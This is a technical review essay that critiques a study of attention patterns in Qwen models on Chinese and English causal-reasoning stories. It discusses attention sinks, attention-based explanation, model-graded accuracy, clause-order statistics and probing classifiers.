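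Neighbouring layers have similar attention patterns in other models. *Kascade* (2025) takes the 256 tokens that receive the most attention in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In most nearby later layers, these tokens receive more than 98% as much attention as the later layer's own top 256. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) also finds very similar attention distributions in adjacent layers. But Wei and colleagues saw attention to word form rise and fall from layer to layer in small Llama models. The effective number of layers for the RCAR curves in Qwen is unknown.

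The tables are also small for this kind of analysis. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with known correlations and found that the method overestimates them when there are few samples per column. They also found that results are unstable at about five samples per column, counting the columns of both tables, which is the typical number in research relating brain measurements to behaviour. The analysis here has four samples per column, because there are 24 layers and six columns.

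Gröger and colleagues calculate a baseline by shuffling the rows of one table many times and scoring each shuffled version. For ordered layers, a simple shuffle would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers and make the baseline too low. They recommend restricted shuffles for dependent data, such as moving whole blocks of rows.

Stories without causes would be an even more informative baseline. Every text passes through the same heads, so two texts may produce similar curves whatever they are about. If matched Chinese and English sentences about unrelated events also scored 0.73, the similarity would not be evidence of anything specific to causal reasoning.

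Wang and colleagues note that the model's accuracy falls in the same order as the SVCCA scores, and infer that the attention patterns encode representations "critical to causal reasoning". But there are only three values, and two unrelated rankings of three items would match one time in six. Each SVCCA score also measures the similarity between two conditions, while each accuracy figure covers only one. Showing that the patterns are critical would require changing them and checking whether the model's answers change.

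### The typological explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in attention to differences in typology. They present each part of this explanation as likely rather than proven.

Linguists call Chinese a topic-prominent language because its sentences often open with the thing they are about and then comment on it. Wang and colleagues first connect this to the higher attention to subjects and to connectives near the start of a sentence. In BICAUSE, however, each clause's subject is also its natural topic, so the data can't separate the two. Separating them would require sentences like 面包他已经烤好了 ("the bread, he has already toasted"), in which the topic is not the subject.

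The results for connectives only partly fit this idea. If sentence-initial connectives generally received more attention in Chinese, "therefore" would too, because it opens the question in both languages. Instead, "therefore" has the largest excess of attention in English over Chinese, while "if", which comes second in both languages, has the largest excess in Chinese over English.

Chinese speakers also often drop subjects that are clear from context, so a subject that does appear may carry more information, and the model may have learned to attend to it more. BICAUSE contains no dropped subjects, so it can't test this explanation. A comparison with Italian would help, since Italian also drops subjects but isn't usually classed as topic-prominent.

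For English, Wang and colleagues argue that verbs carry more of the grammatical information, including tense. The dataset can't test the effect of tense because every English verb is in the present tense. The excess attention to English verbs is also small, and it is absent for the verb of the cause.

The last part of the account is Wang and colleagues' claim about the customary order of causes and effects. The data come closest to testing this part, and the shift towards the first clause in reversed Chinese fits it. But the explanation depends on how often each order occurs in the training text, which Wang and colleagues don't measure.

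They add that the reversed sentence makes the cause harder to find by placing it in a relative clause. That describes the English version, "which originates from toaster heats", better than the Chinese one, where 而这源自 (literally "and this originates from") begins an ordinary clause.

Because the comparison covers only two languages, any difference between them could explain the results, including how the tokenizer splits their words. A stronger test would measure the same components in several topic-prominent languages and several that are not, using both causal and non-causal sentences. If Chinese subjects received just as much extra attention in non-causal sentences, the difference would be about Chinese sentences in general, not how the model processes causes.

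## Why attention weights can mislead

RCAR only partly corrects for word position, so a head that spread its attention evenly would still give the first clause of a story the highest RCAR. Many heads also put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Both effects favour whatever a sentence states first, which is also where Wang and colleagues find especially high attention in Chinese.

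### Scores under even attention

If attention is even, token $j$ gives a weight of $1/j$ to each of the $j$ tokens it can attend to. Token $i$ then receives $1/(i+1)$ from the next token, $1/(i+2)$ from the one after that, and so on up to $1/T$ from the last token. RCAR divides the total by the number of later tokens, so each head contributes

$$\frac{H_T - H_i}{T - i}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}.$$

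In a text of 20 tokens, this is about 0.137 for token 1, 0.067 for token 10 and 0.050 for token 19.

The formula also gives a baseline for the toaster story and its question. The scores below are averages over each clause's subject and verb. They are based on the assumptions that each word or punctuation mark is one token, "once" comes first in both languages and nothing precedes the story.

| | Cause | Intermediate effect | Final effect |
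|---|---|---|---|
| **English, forward** | 0.107 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| **Chinese, forward** | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| **English, reversed** | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| **Chinese, reversed** | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.115 |

If attention is spread evenly, forward order produces the same ranking that Wang and colleagues report for Chinese, so that ranking alone is not evidence that a model focuses on causes. In reversed order, the final effect scores about twice as much as the cause, which fits the shift towards the first clause in Chinese.

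The baseline is almost the same for English, but it doesn't match the English results. Wang and colleagues find that the effects receive more attention than the cause in forward English. Judging by the rankings, then, English is the language that needs a special explanation. The Chinese scores could still be more lopsided than the baseline, but the paper doesn't give them.

Small differences in length also affect the scores. "If" comes two tokens later in the Chinese text than in the English one, so attention spread evenly across tokens would give it 0.052 in Chinese and 0.056 in English. Over 384 heads, the Chinese score would be about 1.8 lower than the English one, whereas the published score is 1.585 higher. Evenly spread attention therefore can't explain why "if" scores higher in Chinese, but a shift of a token or two can change a score by as much as the differences that Wang and colleagues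 interpret.

### Attention sinks

Real heads spread their attention very unevenly. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention whatever its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured sinks with almost the same per-token average as RCAR, but included the weight a token gives itself. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average was above 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. Chat models had about as many sinks as their base models.

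Attention sinks exist partly because softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the start of the text.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need attention sinks for some tasks. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A single layer of softmax attention can get close to zero error only by putting nearly all its weight on the start token wherever there is no trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do this at some position.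 Attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, can solve the task without a sink.

Sinks may also stop the hidden states of different tokens from becoming too similar as successive layers mix them. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". When they removed the start token, the change affected the other tokens' hidden states much more.

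Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that the first token usually becomes the sink because of the causal mask. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens get an average of several, which varies less. In Llama-2-7B, a few neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond strongly to the first token's unaveraged vector and write very large numbers into a few entries of its hidden state. Those entries dominate the token's key in the next layer, and the queries of many heads match that key. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that such keys hardly change from prompt to prompt, which helps explain why the first token's meaning has so little effect on the attention it receives.

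Li and colleagues tested this account by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. That token became a new sink.

The details of attention sinks vary between models. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, and in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace the model's attention sink to the vector for position 1. When they erased the first word's own vector, 99.7% of the attention to the first position remained. When they replaced the position vector with the one for position 2, only 3% remained.

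The layer where the sink appears can also depend on the text. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that Qwen3 formed its sink at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others. If Chinese and English stories differed in this way in Qwen1.5, their RCAR curves would diverge between the two sink layers for a reason unrelated to causality.

### The first word and the chat template

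If the model received each BICAUSE story with nothing before it, the sink could fall on the story's first word. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models without a fixed start token, the sink formed on whatever token came first. In models trained with a fixed start token, removing that token later also removed the sink and made the predictions much worse.

In the reversed stories, the first word is "aroma" or its Chinese equivalent, so a sink there would greatly increase the score of the final effect. The sink would also be hard to recognise. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks by the mismatch between high attention and low information, but "aroma" is informative because it is part of the answer.

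The published scores suggest that the attention sink was not on the story's first word, which is "Once" in forward English. If half of a layer's 16 heads gave "Once" an average weight of 0.3, its RCAR would be at least 2.4, but the plotted scale stops at 1. Unless Wang and colleagues rescaled or cut off the values, either the model's sink is unusually weak or something came before the story in the input. A very weak sink would be surprising, since Yang and Song find sinks in the later Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

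If any text came before the story, it was probably Qwen's chat template. Wang and colleagues mention using system prompts (general instructions) in the matching language, but they print only the ones for GPT-4o, which marked the answers.

A template would also weaken the advantage that early words have when attention is spread evenly. If it added 14 tokens before the story and 5 after the question, the cause in forward English would score 0.037 and the final effect 0.032, so the cause's advantage would fall from 60% to 16%. With a template, therefore, neither a sink on the first word nor evenly spread attention could explain a large shift towards the first clause in Chinese.

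Some of the shift could come from weaker sinks elsewhere in the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports such sinks in 11 model families. They arise mostly in the middle layers and may last only a few layers. Nobody has checked whether the opening noun of a Chinese sentence can become such a sink.

The milder shift in English is also unexplained. If each word is one token, the subjects and verbs in reversed order come at the same positions in both languages. The difference must then come from how the tokenizer splits the words, how attention heads respond to the connectives, or what the model has learned about clause order in each language. Only the last is the habit Wang and colleagues propose.

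A slightly weaker attention sink in Chinese could explain why most components receive more attention there. The 13 published differences add up to about +6.1, or 0.016 per head. If the sink received roughly 1.6 percentage points less attention in Chinese, that much more would be available for the story. A weaker sink wouldn't explain why subjects receive more attention in Chinese while most verbs receive less.

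Attention sinks can hide differences between languages as well as create them. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied how NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, distributes its attention over the source sentence while translating. Punctuation, language tags and special tokens received 83–91% of this attention for four African languages and 80–83% for four other languages, including Chinese.

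When Mutisya and Mugane removed these tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, attention looked much more evenly spread. The African languages, which had looked nearly alike, now differed in how widely and how locally the model attended. The size of the correction is uncertain because the paper gives the share of ordinary words as 9–17% in one place and 30–35% in another. The same filter would be easy to apply to BICAUSE and would show whether the Chinese results depend on the weight on the template and punctuation.

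### What the weights leave out

Attention weights also say little about how much information a head copies. A head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, so a heavily weighted token contributes almost nothing if that vector is short. A simple correction multiplies the weight by the length of the value vector, after the head's output matrix $W_O$ has transformed it:

$$c_{t,t'} = A_{t,t'} \, \lVert v_{t'} W_O \rVert.$$

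Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this kind of measure in 2020. In the following example, with invented numbers, a head processes "bread":

| | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First token** | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 20% |
| **toaster** | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 75% |
| **heats** | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 5% |

The first token has more than five times the weight of "toaster", but "toaster" contributes almost four times as much.

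Attention sinks often receive large weights while contributing little to a head's output. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. They also trained small models with an extra slot that heads could attend to, whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this slot, which contributed nothing to the heads' output, and the models predicted text as well as before. When they gave the slot a large value instead, the weight moved away from it and partly back to the first token.

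RCAR could replace the weights with these products, rescaled so that each row sums to 1. That would reduce the influence of sinks, but a vector's length doesn't indicate its direction. Two large contributions can cancel each other out, or a large one can be irrelevant to the answer. Finding out whether a contribution matters requires an intervention such as activation patching.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

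Researchers were debating what attention weights explain before current language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied attention layers added to recurrent networks, an older design that processes words one at a time. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. They also found very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, and concluded that the original weights didn't explain the prediction.

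Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one example at a time without retraining the model, so a trained model might never produce such weights. They proposed stricter tests, including one that replaces the learned weights with uniform ones. On some datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so the learned weights couldn't explain much there, but on others they carried useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to describe the model's actual computation or only offer a plausible reason for its output.

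Mutisya and Mugane still describe the question as unsettled. Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on GPT-2's attention sink shows how attention weights and interventions can be used together. They started from a visible pattern in the weights, proposed a mechanism and tested it by changing parts of the model, with controls for other explanations. Wang and colleagues look for visible attention patterns in causal stories but don't change the attention they measure.

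### The argument from training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of prediction error. Wang and colleagues defend their use of attention by arguing that if an attention pattern keeps appearing across sentence structures, it must be "useful for minimizing loss". Attention sinks are a good test of this argument because they are among the most consistent patterns in language models.

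Some attention sinks seem to be useful. Ran-Milo proves that softmax attention needs them for certain tasks, and Barbero and colleagues argue that they help models handle long texts. But a sink helps by letting a head do almost nothing, so even if an attention pattern reduces loss, we can't conclude that the model is using the meaning of the words that receive the weight.

Other experiments separate sinks from good predictions. Gu and colleagues trained models with different settings and measured the share of heads with a sink, along with the loss on held-out text (lower is better):

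| Change | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty on large parameters | 15.2% → 41.1% | 3.72 → 3.80 |
| Softmax replaced by sigmoid, small model | 18.2% → 0.4% | 3.73 → 3.70 |
| Softmax replaced by sigmoid, 1 billion parameters | 45.1% → 2.5% | 3.07 → 3.10 |

Sigmoid attention scores each token separately, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. It removed nearly all the attention sinks with little change in loss. The stronger penalty made sinks more common and predictions worse.

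Li and colleagues kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This suppressed the sinks and reduced the loss from 2.78 to 2.74, averaged over four training runs of a small model. Su and colleagues describe a larger experiment with gates, which are learned factors that can reduce a head's output. The gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and reduced the training loss.

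These results show that softmax and the mask can produce a stable pattern that good prediction doesn't otherwise require. They don't show that an ordinary softmax model could lose its sinks without predicting worse, because the models tested differ from it in design. Repeating the BICAUSE measurements on Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, which use gated attention, would help show how far the Chinese pattern depends on a sink, although both also differ from Qwen1.5 in other ways.

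Another problem with the argument is that training reduces the average loss over all the training text, so a head that is useful elsewhere can produce a regular but useless pattern on sentences like "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts". A pattern can even be harmful, as in Wang and colleagues' own account of the reversed Chinese stories, where habit leads the model to wrong answers.

### Separating position from causal role

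Without writing new stories, researchers could control for this by counting only the attention from the words "the final result is" and their Chinese equivalents. Each of these words can attend to the whole chain, so if attention were spread evenly, every word in the chain would get the same score. Ran-Milo and colleagues use a similar restriction for GPT-2, counting only attention from the second half of each text because early tokens can attend to few tokens besides the first. Putting the same neutral opening before every story would also keep the main attention sink outside the story.

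The SVCCA comparison lacks a baseline of stories without causes. Such stories would also show how much of the opening clause's RCAR comes from the sentence frame. For example, "Once toaster heats, phone rings, then rain stops" has the same grammar and length as a BICAUSE chain but describes unrelated events. "Once" may still suggest a causal link, so a second version could begin with "First".

The most direct test would change an event's causal role while keeping its position. The first clause states the cause in "Lina laughed, so Omar smiled" and the effect in "Lina laughed, because Omar smiled". Both sentences are plausible, they differ by one word, and Chinese can express both in the same clause order. The causal mask makes the hidden states for "Lina laughed" identical in the two sentences, so any difference in the attention those words receive must come from the connective and the words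 after it. A head might respond only to the word "because", so the test would need several connectives for each role. If the model tracks causes, attention to "Lina laughed" should change with its role with every connective, and in the same direction in both languages.

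## Accuracy when the effect is stated before the cause

Wang and colleagues argue that the tendency to treat the opening clause of a Chinese sentence as the cause leads to wrong answers when a story opens with the final effect. Their main model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, fits this account, answering 91.2% of the forward Chinese stories correctly but only 76.8% of the reversed ones. Of the other seven models they tested, only Mistral-7B also does worse on the reversed Chinese stories, while the other six do better.

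### Results for the eight models

These are the percentages of correct answers, with the change in percentage points from forward to reversed order:

| Model | English forward | English reversed | Change | Chinese forward | Chinese reversed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 61.0 | 53.2 | −7.8 | 49.8 | 53.2 | +3.4 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 27.0 | 63.8 | +36.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 | +5.0 |
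| **Mistral-7B** | 95.8 | 93.8 | −2.0 | 88.5 | 81.5 | −7.0 |
| **Qwen1.5-1.8B** | 91.0 | 88.5 | −2.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 | −14.4 |
| **Qwen1.5-7B** | 93.2 | 95.5 | +2.3 | 93.5 | 95.5 | +2.0 |
| **Qwen1.5-14B** | 96.8 | 97.5 | +0.7 | 96.0 | 97.5 | +1.5 |
| **Qwen1.5-32B** | 92.8 | 90.5 | −2.3 | 91.8 | 94.0 | +2.2 |
| **Qwen1.5-72B** | 95.5 | 97.0 | +1.5 | 92.2 | 96.2 | +4.0 |

(The body of the article gives 76.5% for Qwen1.5-1.8B on reversed Chinese, but the results for the eight domains average 76.75%.)

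Each percentage comes from 400 stories. At accuracies near 90%, chance could easily produce a change of two or three points, and occasionally one of four. The accuracy of Qwen1.5-1.8B and Mistral-7B in Chinese falls by much more than that, and in all eight domains. For Qwen1.5-1.8B, the drop ranges from 4 points for leisure stories to 30 for shopping. Most of the gains in the larger Qwen models are small enough to be chance, so clause order probably makes little difference to those models.

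If the habit explanation were right in general, stating the effect before the cause should reduce accuracy more in Chinese than in English. It does so in four of the eight models, though in one of these, Qwen1.5-7B, the difference is only 0.3 points. In the other four, Chinese does better than English.

Some of the changes in English accuracy probably have little to do with clause order. Qwen1.5-32B loses 2.3 points in reversed order, but nearly all of the loss comes from leisure stories, where its accuracy falls from 62% to 46%. Across the other seven domains, it averages 97.1% in forward order and 96.9% in reversed order.

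Llama-3.2-3B gets 27.0% of the forward English stories right, less than half the score of the 1-billion-parameter version, but 63.8% of the reversed ones. In the shopping domain, it answers 3 of 50 forward stories correctly and 25 of 50 reversed ones. Wang and colleagues don't comment on this odd result. The low forward score seems more likely to come from the form of the answers than from a failure to follow causes in the easier order. For example, the model may have continued the text without stating a result. Until someone has read its answers, these scores are weak evidence about clause order.

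### How GPT-4o marked the answers

The models complete the question in their own words, so a program can't score the answers by checking for an exact match. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with the expected one, mark it 1 or 0 and give a brief reason. They gave it instructions in English for the English answers and in Chinese for the Chinese ones. They told it to accept synonyms, extra information that doesn't contradict the expected answer, and if-then statements that connect logically to the question.

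The last of these rules is lenient. In one worked example from the instructions, rain floods a field, so practice is cancelled. The question is what happens to practice if it rains. The sample answer, "If the field floods, practice is cancelled," counts as correct although it only repeats the second half of the story. A model could copy that half without connecting the rain to the cancellation. By the same standard, "If bread toasts, aroma spreads" would presumably count as correct.

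Some of the drop in accuracy could also come from losing a shortcut, copying the last clause. Repeating that clause would be right for a forward story, which ends with "then aroma spreads", but wrong for a reversed one, which ends with "which originates from toaster heats". But the shortcut exists in English too, where Qwen1.5-1.8B loses only 2.5 points, so it can't explain the Chinese result without some further difference between the languages.

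Wang and colleagues say they checked the marks by hand, and they released the answers with GPT-4o's reasons. They don't report how often they disagreed with GPT-4o, or whether it was equally strict in both languages. The worked examples all state the cause first, so they don't show how GPT-4o treats reversed stories.

### What the wrong answers might mean

The question in BICAUSE names the cause, as in "if toaster heats, the final result is". The model has to follow the chain from that event to the other end, without deciding which event started it. This makes the question an indirect test of whether the model mistakes the first clause for the cause.

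Wang and colleagues illustrate one wrong answer. Given the reversed Chinese story, the model answers 面包烤熟 ("bread toasts"), which is an effect of the toaster heating, but the final effect is "aroma spreads". If the model had treated the first event in the story as the cause, "toaster heats" would have been the last event and had no effect to give as an answer, so it seems more likely that the model stopped one step early in the causal chain.

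A model could also arrive at "bread toasts" in other ways. In the reversed story, that clause is next to "toaster heats", so a model that looked for the nearest other event would choose it. Most people would also give that answer if asked, without any story, what happens when a toaster heats. Asking the models the questions without the stories would show how many they can answer from general knowledge.

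One example isn't enough to tell which error is typical. Qwen1.5-1.8B gave 93 wrong answers to the reversed Chinese stories. With the released logs, it would be fairly easy to sort them into intermediate effects, repeated causes and other errors.

### Attention shifts without a loss of accuracy

The larger Qwen models are the main problem for the proposed link between attention and accuracy. When the Chinese stories are reversed, Qwen1.5-7B's attention shifts but its accuracy doesn't fall, so a shift in attention evidently isn't enough to cause errors.

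Misdirected attention could still cause the errors in the smallest model, if larger models have other ways of finding the answer. A simple first check is whether Qwen1.5-1.8B attended more to the opening clause in the 93 reversed Chinese stories it got wrong than in the 307 it got right. Wang and colleagues report only averages over stories, so their published results can't show whether it did.

The larger Qwen models presumably trained on similar Chinese text, so they could have learned the same habit. A small model may be worse at handling less common phrasing. The reversed Chinese stories join the last two events with the formal expression 而这源自 ("and this originates from"), and a model that handled it poorly would lose the connection between the toaster and the bread. Rewriting the stories with 因为, the ordinary word for "because", while keeping the effect first would separate the difficulty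 of the phrase from that of the order.

### How often Chinese states the cause first

Wang and colleagues say that reversed causal sentences are rare in native Chinese and common in English. Linguists have counted causal clauses (the clauses that state the cause) in both languages, and their results for Chinese are quite different from this claim.

Traditional grammars treat the cause-first order as the default. But *A unified account of causal clause sequences in Mandarin Chinese* (Song and Tao, 2009) notes that many studies of actual usage have found the opposite for 因为 (*yīnwèi*, "because"). *Chinese causal sequencing and yinwei in conversation and press reportage* (Biq, 1995) is an early example. The main support for the traditional view comes from *The Ordering Distribution and Competing Motivation of Evidential and Logical Causal Clauses* (Fu, 2024), which compared four connectives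 in each language.

| | Type of text | Causal clause comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Biq** | Chinese conversation | 18% |
| **Biq** | Chinese newspapers | 45% |
| **Song and Tao** | Chinese telephone calls | 17% |
| **Song and Tao** | Written Chinese | 32% |
| **Fu** | Written Chinese, four connectives | 79.5% |
| **Fu** | English, four connectives | 13.4% |

Song and Tao's written figure (32%) and Fu's Chinese figure (79.5%) come from the same corpus, and most of the gap is probably due to the choice of connectives. Fu took 100 sentences for each of 因为, 由于 ("due to"), 既然 ("since") and 正是因为 ("precisely because"). Causes introduced by the last three nearly always come before the effect. With 因为 alone, only 34% of the clauses that explain an event come first, and 50% of those that give the speaker's grounds for a claim.

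Sampling each connective equally gives the rarer ones far too much influence on the total. In DiSCUSS, a million-word corpus of spoken Mandarin, 因为 accounts for 94% of 1,421 causal clauses, and causes come first in 49% of cases. Fu's sampling is also biased in the other direction because it leaves out the paired form 因为……所以 ("because … so"), which always puts the cause first.

Chinese puts causal clauses first more often than English does, but stating the effect first is not rare with the most common Chinese causal connective. Song and Tao find that speakers put the cause first mainly to share information, and put it last to help manage their interaction with each other.

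The English figure also fits poorly with the habit explanation. With "because", "for", "since" and "as", English writers put the cause last 86.6% of the time, a stronger preference than Chinese writers show for either order with 因为. One might expect a model that had learned this preference to treat the first clause of an English sentence as the effect.

None of these counts matches BICAUSE closely. Its forward stories use "once", which belongs with the conditional and temporal connectives, and Fu cites earlier work showing that conditional and temporal clauses come first more often than causal ones do. The reversed Chinese stories use 是由于 ("is due to"), which the cause has to follow. The reversed English stories use "due to" and "originates from", which aren't among the connectives Fu counted. The counts also leave out sentences that state a cause and then continue with "so", or with no connective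 at all. The habit explanation depends on how often the training text contains sentences like those in BICAUSE, and that number isn't available.

### The same error in English

Language models also confuse order of mention with causal order in English, where Wang and colleagues expect them to perform well. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly than BICAUSE does in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. They generated chains of events, had a model turn each chain into a short narrative in forward or reversed order, and asked whether one event caused another. One reversed narrative first describes how a wine tasting made a charity fundraiser possible, and then how an art exhibition led to the wine tasting.

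GPT-4o did very well on the forward narratives and considerably worse on the reversed ones, often taking the event mentioned earlier as the cause. Neither asking it to reason step by step nor giving it worked examples helped much. The errors became more common as the chains grew longer. Researchers who hadn't seen the original chains recovered the right order from 98 of 100 sampled narratives, so ambiguous writing doesn't explain the errors.

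Yamin and colleagues almost eliminated the errors by asking GPT-4o to list all the causal links in the narrative and then reading the answer off that list themselves. This worked as well for reversed narratives as for forward ones. When they gave the list back to GPT-4o with the narrative and asked the question again, the improvement disappeared. The model could extract the right structure from the text but didn't reliably use it to answer. If the same is true of Qwen, a wrong answer about a reversed narrative doesn't show that the model failed to represent the causal order.

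BICAUSE may find only small losses in accuracy in English because its chains have just three events and its question names the cause. Its stories also always state the causal relation outright, which probably helps. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025) reports that putting the effect first significantly reduced the performance of some models, particularly when the text only implied the causal relation.

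*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compares models' answers to "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?", which mention the events in opposite orders. Models answered the two questions reasonably consistently when X was the cause. When the questions reversed the true causal direction, consistency dropped markedly, even for models designed for reasoning.

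Order of mention is also easy to confuse with order in time. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) separates them by fine-tuning Llama 2 models on statements about which event happened first, with the order of mention randomised. The models still inferred that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and larger models made this mistake more often. BICAUSE can't detect this mistake because the cause always happens first in its stories, so a model that tracked only time would answer correctly whichever event was mentioned first.

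Newer models still have trouble with time order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on identifying the time relation between every pair of events in 360 English narratives. The models did worst on flashbacks in which the narrative and the list of events in the prompt both put the later event first. Because both orders were reversed together, these cases don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the narrative's order alone.

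### Causal questions in eleven languages

XCOPA, a widely used multilingual test of causal reasoning, covers Chinese and ten other languages. Each question gives a short statement, and the model has to choose the more plausible of two possible causes or effects, so guessing would score about 50%.

*SoT* (2025), which proposes a prompting method for multilingual reasoning, reports these results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model:

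| | Direct question | With the SoT method |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | 10.6% | 76.8% |
| **Italian** | 11.0% | 67.4% |
| **Indonesian** | 15.8% | 66.8% |
| **Quechua** | 19.6% | 50.6% |
| **Swahili** | 16.0% | 50.0% |
| **Average of 11 languages** | 15.0% | 58.8% |

Random guessing between two options should score about 50%, far above 10.6%. The direct scores must therefore mostly reflect answers that couldn't be scored, and the Llama-3.2-3B result on BICAUSE may have a similar cause. With the better prompt, Chinese has the highest score of the 11 languages, while Quechua and Swahili score no better than guessing. The amount of training text in each language is a more obvious explanation for that ranking than clause order.

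XCOPA could still test whether models have learned the Chinese habit of stating causes first. Its questions give the effect first when they ask for a cause, and the cause first when they ask for an effect. If a model has learned to expect causes first, it should do worse on questions that ask for causes, and the gap should be wider in Chinese than in languages without this habit. The published scores combine the two kinds of question, but anyone with the individual answers could separate them.

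## Classifiers trained on attention scores in many languages

Wang and colleagues measured attention in two languages, using a single sentence frame and one total per layer. Another approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the attention weights of every head and test whether it can tell how two pieces of ordinary text are related. In 13 languages, probes trained only on attention weights can often identify relations such as cause and condition, but connectives and differences between datasets may explain much of this success.

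### Training a probe on attention

To train a classifier called a probe, researchers run a language model on texts that people have labelled, record some of the model's internal values and fit the probe to predict the labels from those values. The language model doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on labelled texts that weren't in its training data. If it does better than guessing from how common each label is, the values contain information that helps predict the label.

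In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the attention weights of 23 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Given two spans of text, usually clauses or sentences, the probe classifies the relation between them as one of 17 types. In one English example, the relation between "if the velocity increases" and "then the pressure falls" is a condition.

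Researchers trained these classifiers on attention weights because a model must use attention somewhere to relate one clause to another. But the weights don't show what a head copies, so a relation could be hard to read from them even when it is easy to read from the hidden states.

For each head, the probe gets three numbers:

- $D_1$, the largest attention weight between tokens of the earlier span
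- $D_2$, the largest attention weight between tokens of the later span
- $C$, the largest attention weight that any token in the later span gives to a token in the earlier one

As formulas, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two spans and the attention weights $A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}$ written as for RCAR:

$$D_m^{(l,h)} = \max_{i,j \in s_m} A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}, \qquad C^{(l,h)} = \max_{i \in s_1,\; j \in s_2} A_{j,i}^{(l,h)}$$

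In the invented matrix for "Once toaster heats bread toasts", with the text split after "heats", the largest weight between the spans is the 0.4 from "bread" to "Once", so $C$ is 0.4. $D_1$ is 1, the weight from "Once" to itself, and $D_2$ is 0.3, the weight from "toasts" to "bread". The probe receives the 0.4 but not the words it links, so it can't distinguish attention to the connective from attention to "toaster".

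Eichin and colleagues ran the models on whole documents where possible, in windows of up to 4,000 tokens. Most of the spans therefore don't include the first token, which is usually the main attention sink.

A model with 24 layers of 16 heads, like Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, would produce 3 × 24 × 16 = 1,152 numbers for each pair of spans. Unlike RCAR, a probe can treat each head differently. The probe is a small neural network:

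$$y = \sigma(W_2 \tanh(W_1 a + b_1) + b_2)$$

Here $a$ is the list of numbers from all the heads, and $y$ contains a score for each of the 17 relations. Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$. The function $\sigma$ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. The middle layer has 512 units, so with 1,152 inputs the probe would have about 600,000 parameters. That is small for a language model, but enough for the probe to learn combinations of attention weights that the language model may never use.

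### Accuracy on 26 datasets

The data come from the 2023 edition of DISRPT, a recurring competition in analysing how the parts of a text fit together. They contain 224,281 labelled pairs of spans in 26 datasets. The datasets use four annotation frameworks with different lists of relations. Eichin and colleagues mapped these relations onto their 17 classes.

The reference system is DisCoDisCo, which won the relation task in the 2021 competition. It fine-tunes a pretrained model, so training changes both that model and the classifier on top.

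| Classifier | Average accuracy over the datasets |
|---|---|
| **DisCoDisCo, trained on each dataset separately** | 65.7% |
| **Probe on Aya-23-35B** | 58.2% |
| **Probe on Qwen2.5-72B** | 56.9% |
| **Probe on Llama-3.1-70B** | 56.1% |
| **Probe on Phi-4 (15 billion parameters)** | 51.6% |
| **Probe on Llama-3.2-3B** | 49.1% |
| **DisCoDisCo, trained on all datasets together** | 47.9% |
| **Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B** | 42.0% |
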